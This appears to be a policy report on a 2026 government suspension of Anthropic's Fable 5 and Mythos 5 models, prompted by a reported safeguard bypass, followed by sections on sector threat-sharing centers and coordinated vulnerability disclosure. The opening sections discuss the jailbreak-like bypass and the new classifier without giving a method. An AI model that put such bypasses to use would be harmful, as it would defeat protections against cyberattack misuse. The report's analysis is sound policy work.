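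On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this bypass. A bypass matters to an attacker only if it provides something he could not get more easily elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of line with the research. Anthropic had shared the report with her, so she wasn't a randomly chosen reviewer. But Amazon's report isn't public, and a US official said only that the government had run its own tests, without giving results.

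Anthropic's case is weaker on whether officials should have worried about other gaps. One outside team had found a gap within three days of release. The company wrote that somebody would probably find a "universal" bypass eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. An official who heard about the gap on Thursday night could not know whether it was the worst one.

The two sides' accounts of Friday are also more compatible than they first seem. A company given 90 minutes to withdraw its best product, over a threat nobody will describe, is quite likely to refuse. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, so Anthropic knew about the technical problem. It mainly lacked an explanation of why officials thought the problem was so serious and what would satisfy them.

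Each side had reasons to distrust the other. Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. This history made the order look like punishment to many people, especially since the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with comparable abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models hadn't reached Mythos's level. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, which suggests that the worry went beyond Anthropic.

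Anthropic and the government also quarreled over who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 trusted organizations, which they approved, and then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already wanted for a different reason.

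### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Tom Brown, a co-founder with the technical knowledge to go through the model's behavior in detail with government specialists, became more involved.

Anthropic first argued that it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the NSA told the company that its changes weren't good enough, according to the US official quoted by Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers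 tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account unless CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of trusted partners, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put at more than 100 US institutions. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the ban until Commerce withdrew the order completely on June 30, and it returned the next day.

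Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for how serious a bypass is. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a bypass takes a user beyond publicly available tools. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on June 12 about how far the bypass went beyond such tools, they would have had much less to argue about.

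### What defenders lost

The order probably did less damage to banks, utilities and hospitals than the headlines implied, because the models had been available for less than four days and few organizations can have built much on them. The order also did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that several Glasswing members told Bloomberg they could still use it, and that the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed this publicly. Opus 4.8 also remained on sale.

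The EU's cybersecurity agency, Enisa, became the first EU body with access to Mythos at the start of June and lost it after the order. Firms that had connected their software to Fable 5 faced interruptions, and regulated firms can't always switch straight to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check validation procedures and industry rules before rerouting their work. A hospital whose billing software relied on Fable 5, for example, might have needed internal approval to use a replacement, even if one was available and worked.

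By June 16, nearly 150 security professionals had signed an open letter objecting to the order. The letter's organizer, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the industrial-security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that attackers should be presumed to have models almost as good already, so the restriction would mainly bind defenders. This is a fair argument against a long ban, but this one lasted 18 days and Mythos Preview kept running at some of the firms most involved, so the loss was real but modest.

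Sector regulators seem to have had no part in the decision. Published accounts name Commerce, CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, but no banking, energy or health regulator. Bessent spoke for the financial system to some extent, and the OCC is formally part of the Treasury, so bank supervisors may have heard something informally. There is less reason to think that anyone spoke for hospitals or power companies. Commerce chose the trusted partners without any visible advice from the officials who know which utilities or hospital suppliers most needed the model. Semafor describes these partners only as major companies and government agencies, so it is unclear how many hospitals or utilities got Mythos 5 back early.

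### The case for acting first

Officials had a better case than many critics acknowledged. The warning came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal, which makes it more credible than a tip from a competitor. Anthropic itself had said publicly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Amodei had written that same month that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Congress had not created that power, so Commerce used an older one it already had.

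Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, argues for speed in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious move is to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards, because the government can restore a model in a day but can't retrieve an exploit that someone has already obtained. That reasoning is sound for the first few days but much less persuasive for the second week, when the government had had time to test the claim and millions of people were still waiting for access.

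The order led Anthropic to close the gap within three weeks and give the government more access to its future models than it had before. It is unclear whether this required a worldwide ban. The company says the gap gave attackers nothing new. If so, the fix mostly provided reassurance, and it caused more false alarms. The concessions on testing are more valuable, but Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years and might have agreed to most of them anyway.

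Despite these gains, the government left every developer guessing what would justify the next letter. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can build a model that is impossible to misuse, so requiring perfect safeguards would rule out useful models. The order may also make a firm that finds a similar gap in a partner's model hesitate to tell an official. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Anthropic, to its credit, responded by inviting more outside researchers to report bypasses.

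### What reasons and a deadline would have changed

Four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests supported the order and who ran them, whether other models had the same ability, when the government first told Anthropic of its concern, and what would lead it to lift the restriction. A decent procedure would have required Commerce to answer roughly these questions before or soon after it acted.

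The most important question is whether other public models could do the tasks in Amazon's report as well as Fable 5. CAISI could have tested GPT-5.5 and a few others, probably within a day or two. If they had matched Fable 5, the government would have had little reason to keep Fable 5 offline. If Fable 5 had done much better, officials would have had evidence that could persuade Congress and other developers.

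Written reasons would also have shown how poorly the order fit the concern. Amazon had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. That was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, its only users, because it had fewer safeguards by design. Worry about the South Korean company might have been a reason, but Commerce could have removed that company or shortened the list and left American infrastructure firms connected. It did something close to this on June 26, and with written reasons it could probably have done so in the first week.

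A deadline would have put pressure on the government as well as on Anthropic. If the order had expired after seven days unless Commerce renewed it in writing, officials would have had to either name what was still missing or let the order lapse on June 19, three days after the talks stalled. If it had lapsed, Fable 5 would have returned 11 days earlier.

None of this would have required the government to delay its June 12 order. It could have acted that Friday and given Anthropic its reasons on Monday. It could not have published them in full, because a detailed account of a bypass also helps attackers, but a confidential version for the company and a short public summary would have been enough. Mayer Brown suggests a more lasting solution, which is for Commerce to publish the technical thresholds that concern it so that every developer knows them.

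The same procedure could give sector regulators a role without giving them power over the model. Commerce could send them the confidential reasons and ask, within a day, which supervised firms use the model for defense and what would stop working without it. A bank supervisor could answer from its existing contacts with large banks, while a health regulator would probably have to phone hospitals and their software suppliers. The regulators could also tell firms in advance that they may switch models in an emergency and complete the usual validation afterwards.

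## Threat-sharing bodies in finance, electricity and health

Commerce's June order had to reach only one company, but a warning to thousands of banks, utilities or hospitals needs a channel to all of them. Each of these industries already has one, an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which collects reports of attacks from firms in its sector and passes warnings to the others. The US government began encouraging industries to set up ISACs in 1998. They are an obvious place for a regulator to turn after hearing privately about a dangerous model, although they were not designed for this kind of warning.

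### From one firm's report to a warning for all

Suppose a bank's security team finds that someone has been emailing its staff links to a fake login page. The team posts the page's address and the details of the emails on the ISAC's secure website, with or without the bank's name. The ISAC's analysts check the report, remove anything that identifies the bank or its customers, and look for similar reports. They send a warning to the other members, often in a format that security software can read. A second bank blocks the address, searches its records for it, and tells the ISAC if it finds a match. After three or four matches, the analysts can see a campaign that no single bank could have noticed.

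Removing an organization's name from a report does not always hide the source. If only two utilities use a particular control system, a report about that system practically identifies them.

Each warning carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of color codes that tells recipients how far they may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the protocol. The current version, from 2022, has five labels:

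- TLP:RED is only for the people in the meeting or conversation.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows recipients to tell colleagues who need to know, but nobody outside their organization.
- TLP:AMBER also allows them to tell clients who need the information to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider community, such as the whole sector, but not on public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with anyone. Earlier versions called this label WHITE, and two of the ISACs still used that name in 2026.

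The labels depend on trust, since breaking one is not in itself illegal. Health-ISAC's *Daily Cyber Headlines* (2025), a digest marked GREEN, appeared on the public website of the American Hospital Association. Health-ISAC may have agreed to this, and the digest mostly listed news stories, so it probably did no harm. Publishing a capability disclosure in the same way could do serious harm. The strictest label, RED, would also be a problem for a regulator, because an official who hears a disclosure marked RED is not allowed to tell even the colleagues who would have to work on it. The official should ask the developer at the start for AMBER+STRICT.

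A typical warning is specific. In January 2026 a researcher reported an 11-year-old flaw in telnetd, a program that lets people log in to a machine remotely. Eight days later, when attackers were already using the flaw, Health-ISAC's *Active Exploitations of an 11-Year-Old Critical Telnetd Vulnerability (CVE-2026-24061)* (2026) gave health care providers steps that a hospital technician could take the same afternoon: switch the program off, install a fixed version, or isolate equipment they could not patch.

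### The three centers compared

| | FS-ISAC (finance) | E-ISAC (electricity) | Health-ISAC (health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1999 | 1999 | 2010 |
| Members | About 5,000 firms in some 70 countries | More than 1,900 member and partner organizations in North America | Roughly a thousand organizations, including hospitals, insurers, and drug and device makers |
| Funding | Dues that rise with a firm's size | Mainly NERC's budget, which utilities pay for through charges that FERC approves | Dues that rise with revenue, plus sponsors |
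| Tie to the regulator | Independent nonprofit | Division of NERC, which enforces grid standards | Independent nonprofit |

The way a center raises money affects which firms it reaches. Utilities pay for the E-ISAC whether or not they use it, so a small one has little reason to stay out. According to *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), by the head of the E-ISAC, the center's members serve more than 85 percent of the electricity meters in North America. A small hospital has to find the money for Health-ISAC's dues, and the United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals. Many belong to larger systems that can join on their behalf, but the hospitals left out are probably small ones with few security staff, the kind whose networks AISI's practice network most resembled.

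Large memberships also make secrecy harder. In 2016 eight of the biggest US banks set up a smaller center under FS-ISAC to work on threats to the whole financial system. Two years later FS-ISAC started a separate forum, called CERES, for central banks and regulators to exchange warnings among themselves. A bank supervisor could use a forum like that to discuss a capability disclosure with other supervisors without telling 5,000 firms.

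### Why utilities worry about the E-ISAC

The E-ISAC's parent, NERC, can fine utilities heavily. In 2019 it announced a $10 million settlement with a utility company over 127 violations of its security standards. A utility that discovers an intruder may also discover that the intruder got in because someone failed to install a patch the standards required. A full description of the break-in would help other utilities protect themselves, but it would also reveal the violation to an organization that can fine the utility.

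Under a 2013 policy, E-ISAC staff may not pass information about possible violations to NERC's enforcement staff, and Ball says that NERC and the E-ISAC follow a strict code of conduct. Members can also report anonymously. The separation covers only information that goes through the E-ISAC, so enforcement staff can still learn about the same problem, such as a missing patch, from an audit or the utility's required filings. A binding standard also requires utilities to report some cyber incidents to the E-ISAC.

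The separation ends near the top of the organization. Ball is also a senior vice president of NERC, and NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) list him among the NERC staff at an April board meeting. The same board oversees both sides. NERC wrote the rule, employs everyone it applies to, and would have to discipline anyone who broke it. The number of utilities that belong suggests this arrangement works reasonably well, but a utility still has to trust NERC to police itself.

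The same problem would arise if a bank regulator asked banks to report which flaws a new AI model had found in their systems. A regulator that wants honest answers needs to say beforehand who will see them and whether examiners can use them.

### The 2015 Act and its repeated expiry

Congress tried to ease this fear with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law lets private organizations share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government for security purposes, after removing personal information unrelated to the threat. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), firms that follow the rules are protected from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the sharing, and regulators generally cannot base enforcement on what firms share. The law also exempts shared information from public records requests and preserves legal privilege,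 as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains.

These protections have gaps. The ban on regulatory use applies to federal, state, tribal and local governments, but NERC is a private nonprofit, so a utility that reports to the E-ISAC seems to depend mostly on NERC's own policy for protection.

The protection against lawsuits is also narrower for an AI developer than for a bank. A firm that shares with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be protected. The law makes an exception for a firm that tells its own regulator about a threat, so a bank is still protected if it calls the OCC. An AI developer that makes the same call probably isn't, because the OCC doesn't regulate it.

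A capability claim may not count as a cyber threat indicator. The definition covers security flaws and methods of exploiting them, so a developer's report of a specific flaw qualifies. It also covers "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", but the law defines a threat as an action, and a capability that nobody has used against anyone is not an action. A court might still read the definition broadly enough to include capability claims, but a cautious lawyer would probably tell the developer to arrange confidentiality by contract.

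The law has also become unreliable. Its original ten-year term expired on September 30, 2025, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and returned on February 3, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the February renewal was retroactive to the first expiry. The retroactive renewal helps firms that shared information during the gap, but a lawyer advising one in October 2025 could not have counted on it.

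A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the cyber information-sharing law's expiry date to December 11, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's protections through 2035. The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In early December, eight months after the Mythos announcement, the law was due to expire within days.

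Homeland Security has also replaced a council where executives and officials could discuss threats without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The new council's charter omits those protections, according to Health SystemCIO's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, objected that industry leaders had relied on the protections to speak candidly.

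### Does sharing work?

The best-documented program, Automated Indicator Sharing, has been disappointing. The 2015 Act led to this free CISA service, which sends out suspicious internet addresses and similar data in machine-readable form. Homeland Security's inspector general audits it every two years. The audit covering 2017 and 2018 found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. For 2019 and 2020, CISA reported that the volume of indicators rose 162 percent but could not validate the figure. The 2024 audit found that volume fell 93 percent between 2020 and 2022 and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. Much of the drop came after one federal agency stopped contributing because of security concerns.

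If a sharing service loses most of its volume when one contributor leaves, few firms were contributing much. Firms can receive the data without sending any, which spares them the work and legal risk of contributing. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined a wider set of sharing programs. It counted 11 methods used by 14 federal agencies and identified six continuing challenges. It also recommended measures of results, because the national strategy included no good way to assess whether sharing improved security.

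Bouwman and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness in *Helping Hands* (2022), a study of a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that collected malicious web addresses during the Covid-19 pandemic. The group mostly repackaged material from existing sources. Security services already knew 58 percent of the addresses on its list, but only 25 percent of those related to Covid-19. The volunteers' finds were therefore more likely to be new to security services when they looked for something new and specific, although the Covid-19 addresses made up less than 4 percent of the list.

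The E-ISAC has a stronger example from a smaller, closer group. It manages a program in which utilities let government laboratories analyze their network data. According to Ball, the program began warning participants about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA publicly disclosed the group. This account comes from the program's own manager, and the testimony doesn't include a count of the intrusions prevented. Still, seven months' notice of a real intruder is far more useful than a million unexplained addresses. Programs seem to work better when members know each other and specialists interpret the data.

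Nobody seems to have shown that ISAC members suffer fewer break-ins than similar firms that don't belong. This would be hard to study, because firms that join probably take security more seriously to begin with.

### What each center did about frontier models

FS-ISAC responded first, on April 19, twelve days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) advised firms to patch externally accessible systems before internal ones, cut the time allowed for fixes from weeks to days, and replace software that its makers no longer support. The notice contains nine recommendations and does not name any model.

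The notice was public and came almost four weeks before the British authorities' statement, which covered many of the same points. According to Insurance Journal, a British group co-chaired by the Bank of England also encouraged firms to review recent guidance that appears to be from FS-ISAC.

FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* later extended the list to twelve recommendations, using lessons from members with access to frontier models. Like the first version, it tells firms to assume that attackers are exploiting, or about to exploit, every vulnerability. The deadline for repairs is now "hours or days", depending on how exposed a system is, so a small team can work out what to fix first. The update also adds advice on open-source software, powerful accounts and firms' own AI agents, and asks members to share what they learn about "model capabilities".

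On May 12, Health-ISAC and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics published a bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026). It described the model's offensive abilities as unprecedented and said that the model allowed non-experts to carry out complex exploits. The evidence for the claim about non-experts appears to be Anthropic's own account of engineers who obtained working exploits overnight, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* lists among the findings. A hospital board could easily mistake the bulletin for independent confirmation of Anthropic's account.

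The bulletin's forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Health-ISAC expected Chinese companies to match Mythos in 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. It also expected unregulated tools of this kind to spread across the internet by the middle or end of 2026. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, still trailed the leading American systems on exploits.

The practical advice was better. According to Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, its chief executive, Denise Anderson, said that hospitals would have to patch faster and plan how to take devices offline while they did so. Banks rarely have to plan for this because they can schedule an outage for Sunday night, but a ward may need its patient monitors at any hour. In July Health-ISAC published a white paper on frontier AI and the risks from suppliers.

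The E-ISAC does not appear to have published anything comparable in 2026, though it may well have warned members through its private portal, where much of its material goes. Others spoke publicly for the industry. A representative of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, told S&P Global in July that patches would have to come as fast as the new models could find flaws.

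### How well a capability disclosure fits

Most ISAC warnings describe something that has already happened. Members can search their records for a malicious address, but they won't find traces of a model that attackers don't have yet. The telnetd bulletin named a program, a version and a fix. FS-ISAC had no such details to offer in April, which explains why its first notice reads much like ordinary security advice. An ISAC can still deliver such advice quickly to the people who do the security work.

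Members share partly because they expect help in return. A bank that reports an attack today may receive another bank's warning next month. Because an AI developer isn't a bank, it gets little from such an exchange apart from goodwill and perhaps customers. The E-ISAC partly addresses this problem with a program for outside suppliers, which had 22 members in late 2025, mostly equipment makers and security firms. An AI company could join on similar terms.

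Developers can see criminals and spies misusing models already on sale, and this kind of information does suit an ISAC very well. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a largely automated attack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring. Anthropic had details of the attack that ISAC members could use in the ordinary way. In November a US government task force discussed how to encourage banks and energy companies to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such reports would help with attacks that have started, but not with a model still in the laboratory.

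A more awkward problem is that a disclosure can help the developer sell its products. Mak's *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive has met power company executives to discuss grid security and has offered OpenAI's cyber services as part of the solution. The companies at one meeting included Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern and NextEra. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI also joined a pilot, involving the ISAC for state and local governments, to help those governments find flaws. These offers may be valuable, especially to local governments with fewer than five security staff. But when an ISAC passes on a developer's warning, it also advertises the developer's product, and members may trust the advertisement more because it came from the ISAC.

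Secrecy is hardest in finance, because many of FS-ISAC's members trade shares. A TLP label limits whom recipients may tell but does not stop them from trading on the news. Sending an early disclosure to 5,000 firms would be close to publishing it.

A regulator would therefore do better to keep the original disclosure within a small group and use the ISAC for advice that can be public. The ISAC could also help check the claim. Some FS-ISAC members have used frontier models on their own systems, and the center could ask them how many serious flaws the models found, how many were false alarms and how long the repairs took. It could then give supervisors the totals without naming any bank. Supervisors would then have much of the information Frank Elderson wanted from the American banks.

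### The AI center that has not opened

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a new center, the AI-ISAC, to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the job to Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's CAISI and the White House's cyber director. The center could have solved part of the membership problem because AI developers would have belonged from the start, alongside the industries at risk.

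Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February 2026 that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said talks with industry were continuing. He did not know when the center, known as the AI-ISAC, would be ready, and he wanted to take the time to get the relationship right. The government does not appear to have announced an opening since. When Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos Preview before April 7, there was no AI-ISAC to receive the warning. By July, Hersman (2026) was arguing in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a different body, an "AI threat fusion center".

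The government has since focused on Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for specific software flaws that AI has found. An AI-ISAC would still have a separate purpose if it accepted claims about what models can do, but the Action Plan's phrase "AI-security threat information" does not make clear whether it would. According to CNAS, the administration's plans for AI risks, including the AI-ISAC, also rely heavily on the 2015 Act. If the Act lapses on December 11, developers who join the new center would lack the legal protection that persuaded many banks and utilities to share information.

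## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws, from Meltdown and Spectre to PHP2Shell

Threat-sharing centers mostly pass on news of attacks that have already begun. Security researchers have more practice with dangers that only a few people know about, because they regularly find serious flaws before any attacker does. Their usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. Some proposals for AI capability disclosures follow this procedure, and its record since 2017 helps show which parts are worth copying.

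### From the first report to publication

Only the maker can fix the product for everyone, so the first step depends on someone there reading the report. Five American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published advice in July 2026 on how software makers should receive and handle such reports, according to Inside Privacy.

If the maker doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many makers' products, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which the US government set up at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that CERT/CC checks the report, tries to contact the maker and plans the publication date. It usually shows both sides a draft notice a week or two before publishing, but has the final say over what appears on its site. CERT/CC sells no software, so it has little reason to protect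 one maker or embarrass another.

Everyone who learns of the flaw then keeps it secret for an agreed period, the embargo, because publishing before a fix exists mostly helps attackers. The embargo has a deadline because makers can otherwise put off the repair indefinitely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the limit at 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

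CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day rule, and critics objected immediately. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC answers that large organizations already struggle to meet a 45-day deadline, and that researchers with no responsible channel tend to publish flaws to force makers to act.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days for a fix, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days, but the company may give its own customers the details before a patch exists. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing the maker, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. It withholds the technical details, so users know that a fix is due while attackers learn little.

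The maker publishes the patch and the warning together because the patch reveals the flaw. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and the makers wrote patches that did not make it obvious. According to Moussouris's *PHP2Shell* (2026), that helped keep the details secret for 13 days, until a security company accidentally published them. In July 2026, attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of websites, about 90 minutes after the patch came out (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026).

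### Meltdown and Spectre

On June 1, 2017, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm that a common method of speeding up processors could let one program read another program's data. The flaws became known as Meltdown and Spectre. Several other teams found them independently that year. Nobody could replace the world's processors, so the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to write workarounds. Google twice extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline, and the companies agreed to publish on January 9, 2018.

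Intel and the other companies chose whom to tell about the flaws before they became public. The large American technology firms knew, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had also told two Chinese customers, Lenovo and Alibaba. The developers of the FreeBSD operating system found out in late December. The developers of OpenBSD, a similar system, and many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news.

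Intel did not tell the US government either. It explained to House members in February 2018 that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Google said it had left the decision to the chipmakers, as it normally did. No law required any of them to tell the authorities. CERT/CC also had no advance notice, and it first advised the public to replace the affected processors, which almost nobody could do. It soon advised installing updates instead. A coordinator with even a few weeks' notice would probably have avoided that mistake.

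The embargo ended after 216 days, six days early and before some makers had finished their patches. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them hurrying through a large change to the core of the system without fully explaining it. On December 26, an AMD engineer wrote publicly that AMD's chips did not need the change and gave a reason that pointed to the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on January 2, and the companies released their own accounts the next day.

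At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Bill Nelson said it was highly likely that the Chinese government had known about the flaws before the American government did. Senator Maggie Hassan objected that the chip companies had known for six months before they told the Department of Homeland Security. There is no public evidence that Lenovo or Alibaba passed anything on, and Alibaba called the suggestion baseless. But the senators had a point about the risk. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so if a similar group of companies were warned early today, the Chinese government would probably find out too.

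### What regulators could have done with earlier notice

Bank, energy and health regulators could not have fixed the chips affected by Meltdown and Spectre, and warning thousands of firms in the autumn of 2017 would have ended the embargo. An attacker had to run a program on the same machine, so the most exposed systems were computers that strangers share, such as cloud servers, and the largest cloud companies already knew about the flaws.

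Earlier notice would have helped more with the side effects of the patches. In January 2018 a Microsoft update stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting. Intel told customers on January 22 to stop installing some of its updates because they made machines restart unexpectedly. Rockwell Automation, which makes factory control equipment, reported that the Windows update caused errors in its software.

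Intel told the House members that it had not analyzed the effect on critical infrastructure because it did not think the flaws could affect industrial control systems. But much control software runs on ordinary Windows computers with Intel chips. One energy official notified in November could have questioned that assumption and asked Intel to bring in the main equipment makers, who could have tested the updates before any utility installed them. A health official could have made the same request for hospital equipment. Bank supervisors could have warned a few payment operators to plan for spare capacity, because the patched machines ran some tasks more slowly.

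All of this would have required only one or two technical people in each sector and a few weeks. It would have increased the risk of a leak only modestly, because many companies already knew.

Companies are still reluctant to tell governments about flaws that have no fix. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, raised this problem in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* while discussing the new US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. He wants clearer legal protection for firms that report voluntarily.

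### PHP2Shell

PHP, a free programming language, powers about 70 percent of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed signs of a memory error while fixing a different problem. Nobody could show how to attack it, and every proposed repair risked breaking something else. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and started for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the nonprofit that pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

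The developers had suspected a problem for two years but could not show that it was dangerous. AI-assisted researchers then found the attack. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, under an OpenAI program for protecting open-source software. On August 11, it reported that someone without a login could use the error to run code on a server. Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI reported the same underlying error that day, and the security company Wiz followed on August 24. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the August and September reports with making the full danger clear.

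The fix took 71 days. Under CERT/CC's default rule, the flaws would have become public on September 25, almost four weeks before the patch, although CERT/CC would probably have granted more time for a repair this deep in the software. During the embargo, security companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters to block attacks. This time, governments also knew about the flaws. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and its partners brought in White House offices, CISA and foreign agencies. The published list includes no financial, energy or health regulator.

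The embargo broke down on October 20, two days before the planned release, when the reference numbers of the two flaws began circulating online. The PHP team announced that a fix was coming and moved it forward by a day. Half an hour later Calif mistakenly posted a video of an attack. The next morning Chainguard, which sells ready-made software packages, published packages containing the patch it had received in confidence. The official release came more than six hours later.

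Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that he acted because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation called it a unilateral breach and said that it had found no working public exploit. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, also concludes that the reports of attacks don't hold up. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, gives Lorenc some support by dating the first attempts to October 17, but attempts don't show that any attack succeeded. Chainguard's early release protected its own customers but gave attackers a patch to study before everyone else was protected, and the WordPress case suggests that six hours is enough time to turn a patch into an exploit.

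Lorenc also described how an attacker may need only a hint, which Moussouris calls "a disclosure in skilled hands." After a researcher mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, Lorenc's team used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night.

Attempts to exploit the flaw rose quickly after the release on October 21. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, Cloudflare counted thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said planners had expected attackers to move much faster. One research team built a working exploit in less than a day. SC Media UK reported on October 26 that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers,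 but it had no reports of mass break-ins.

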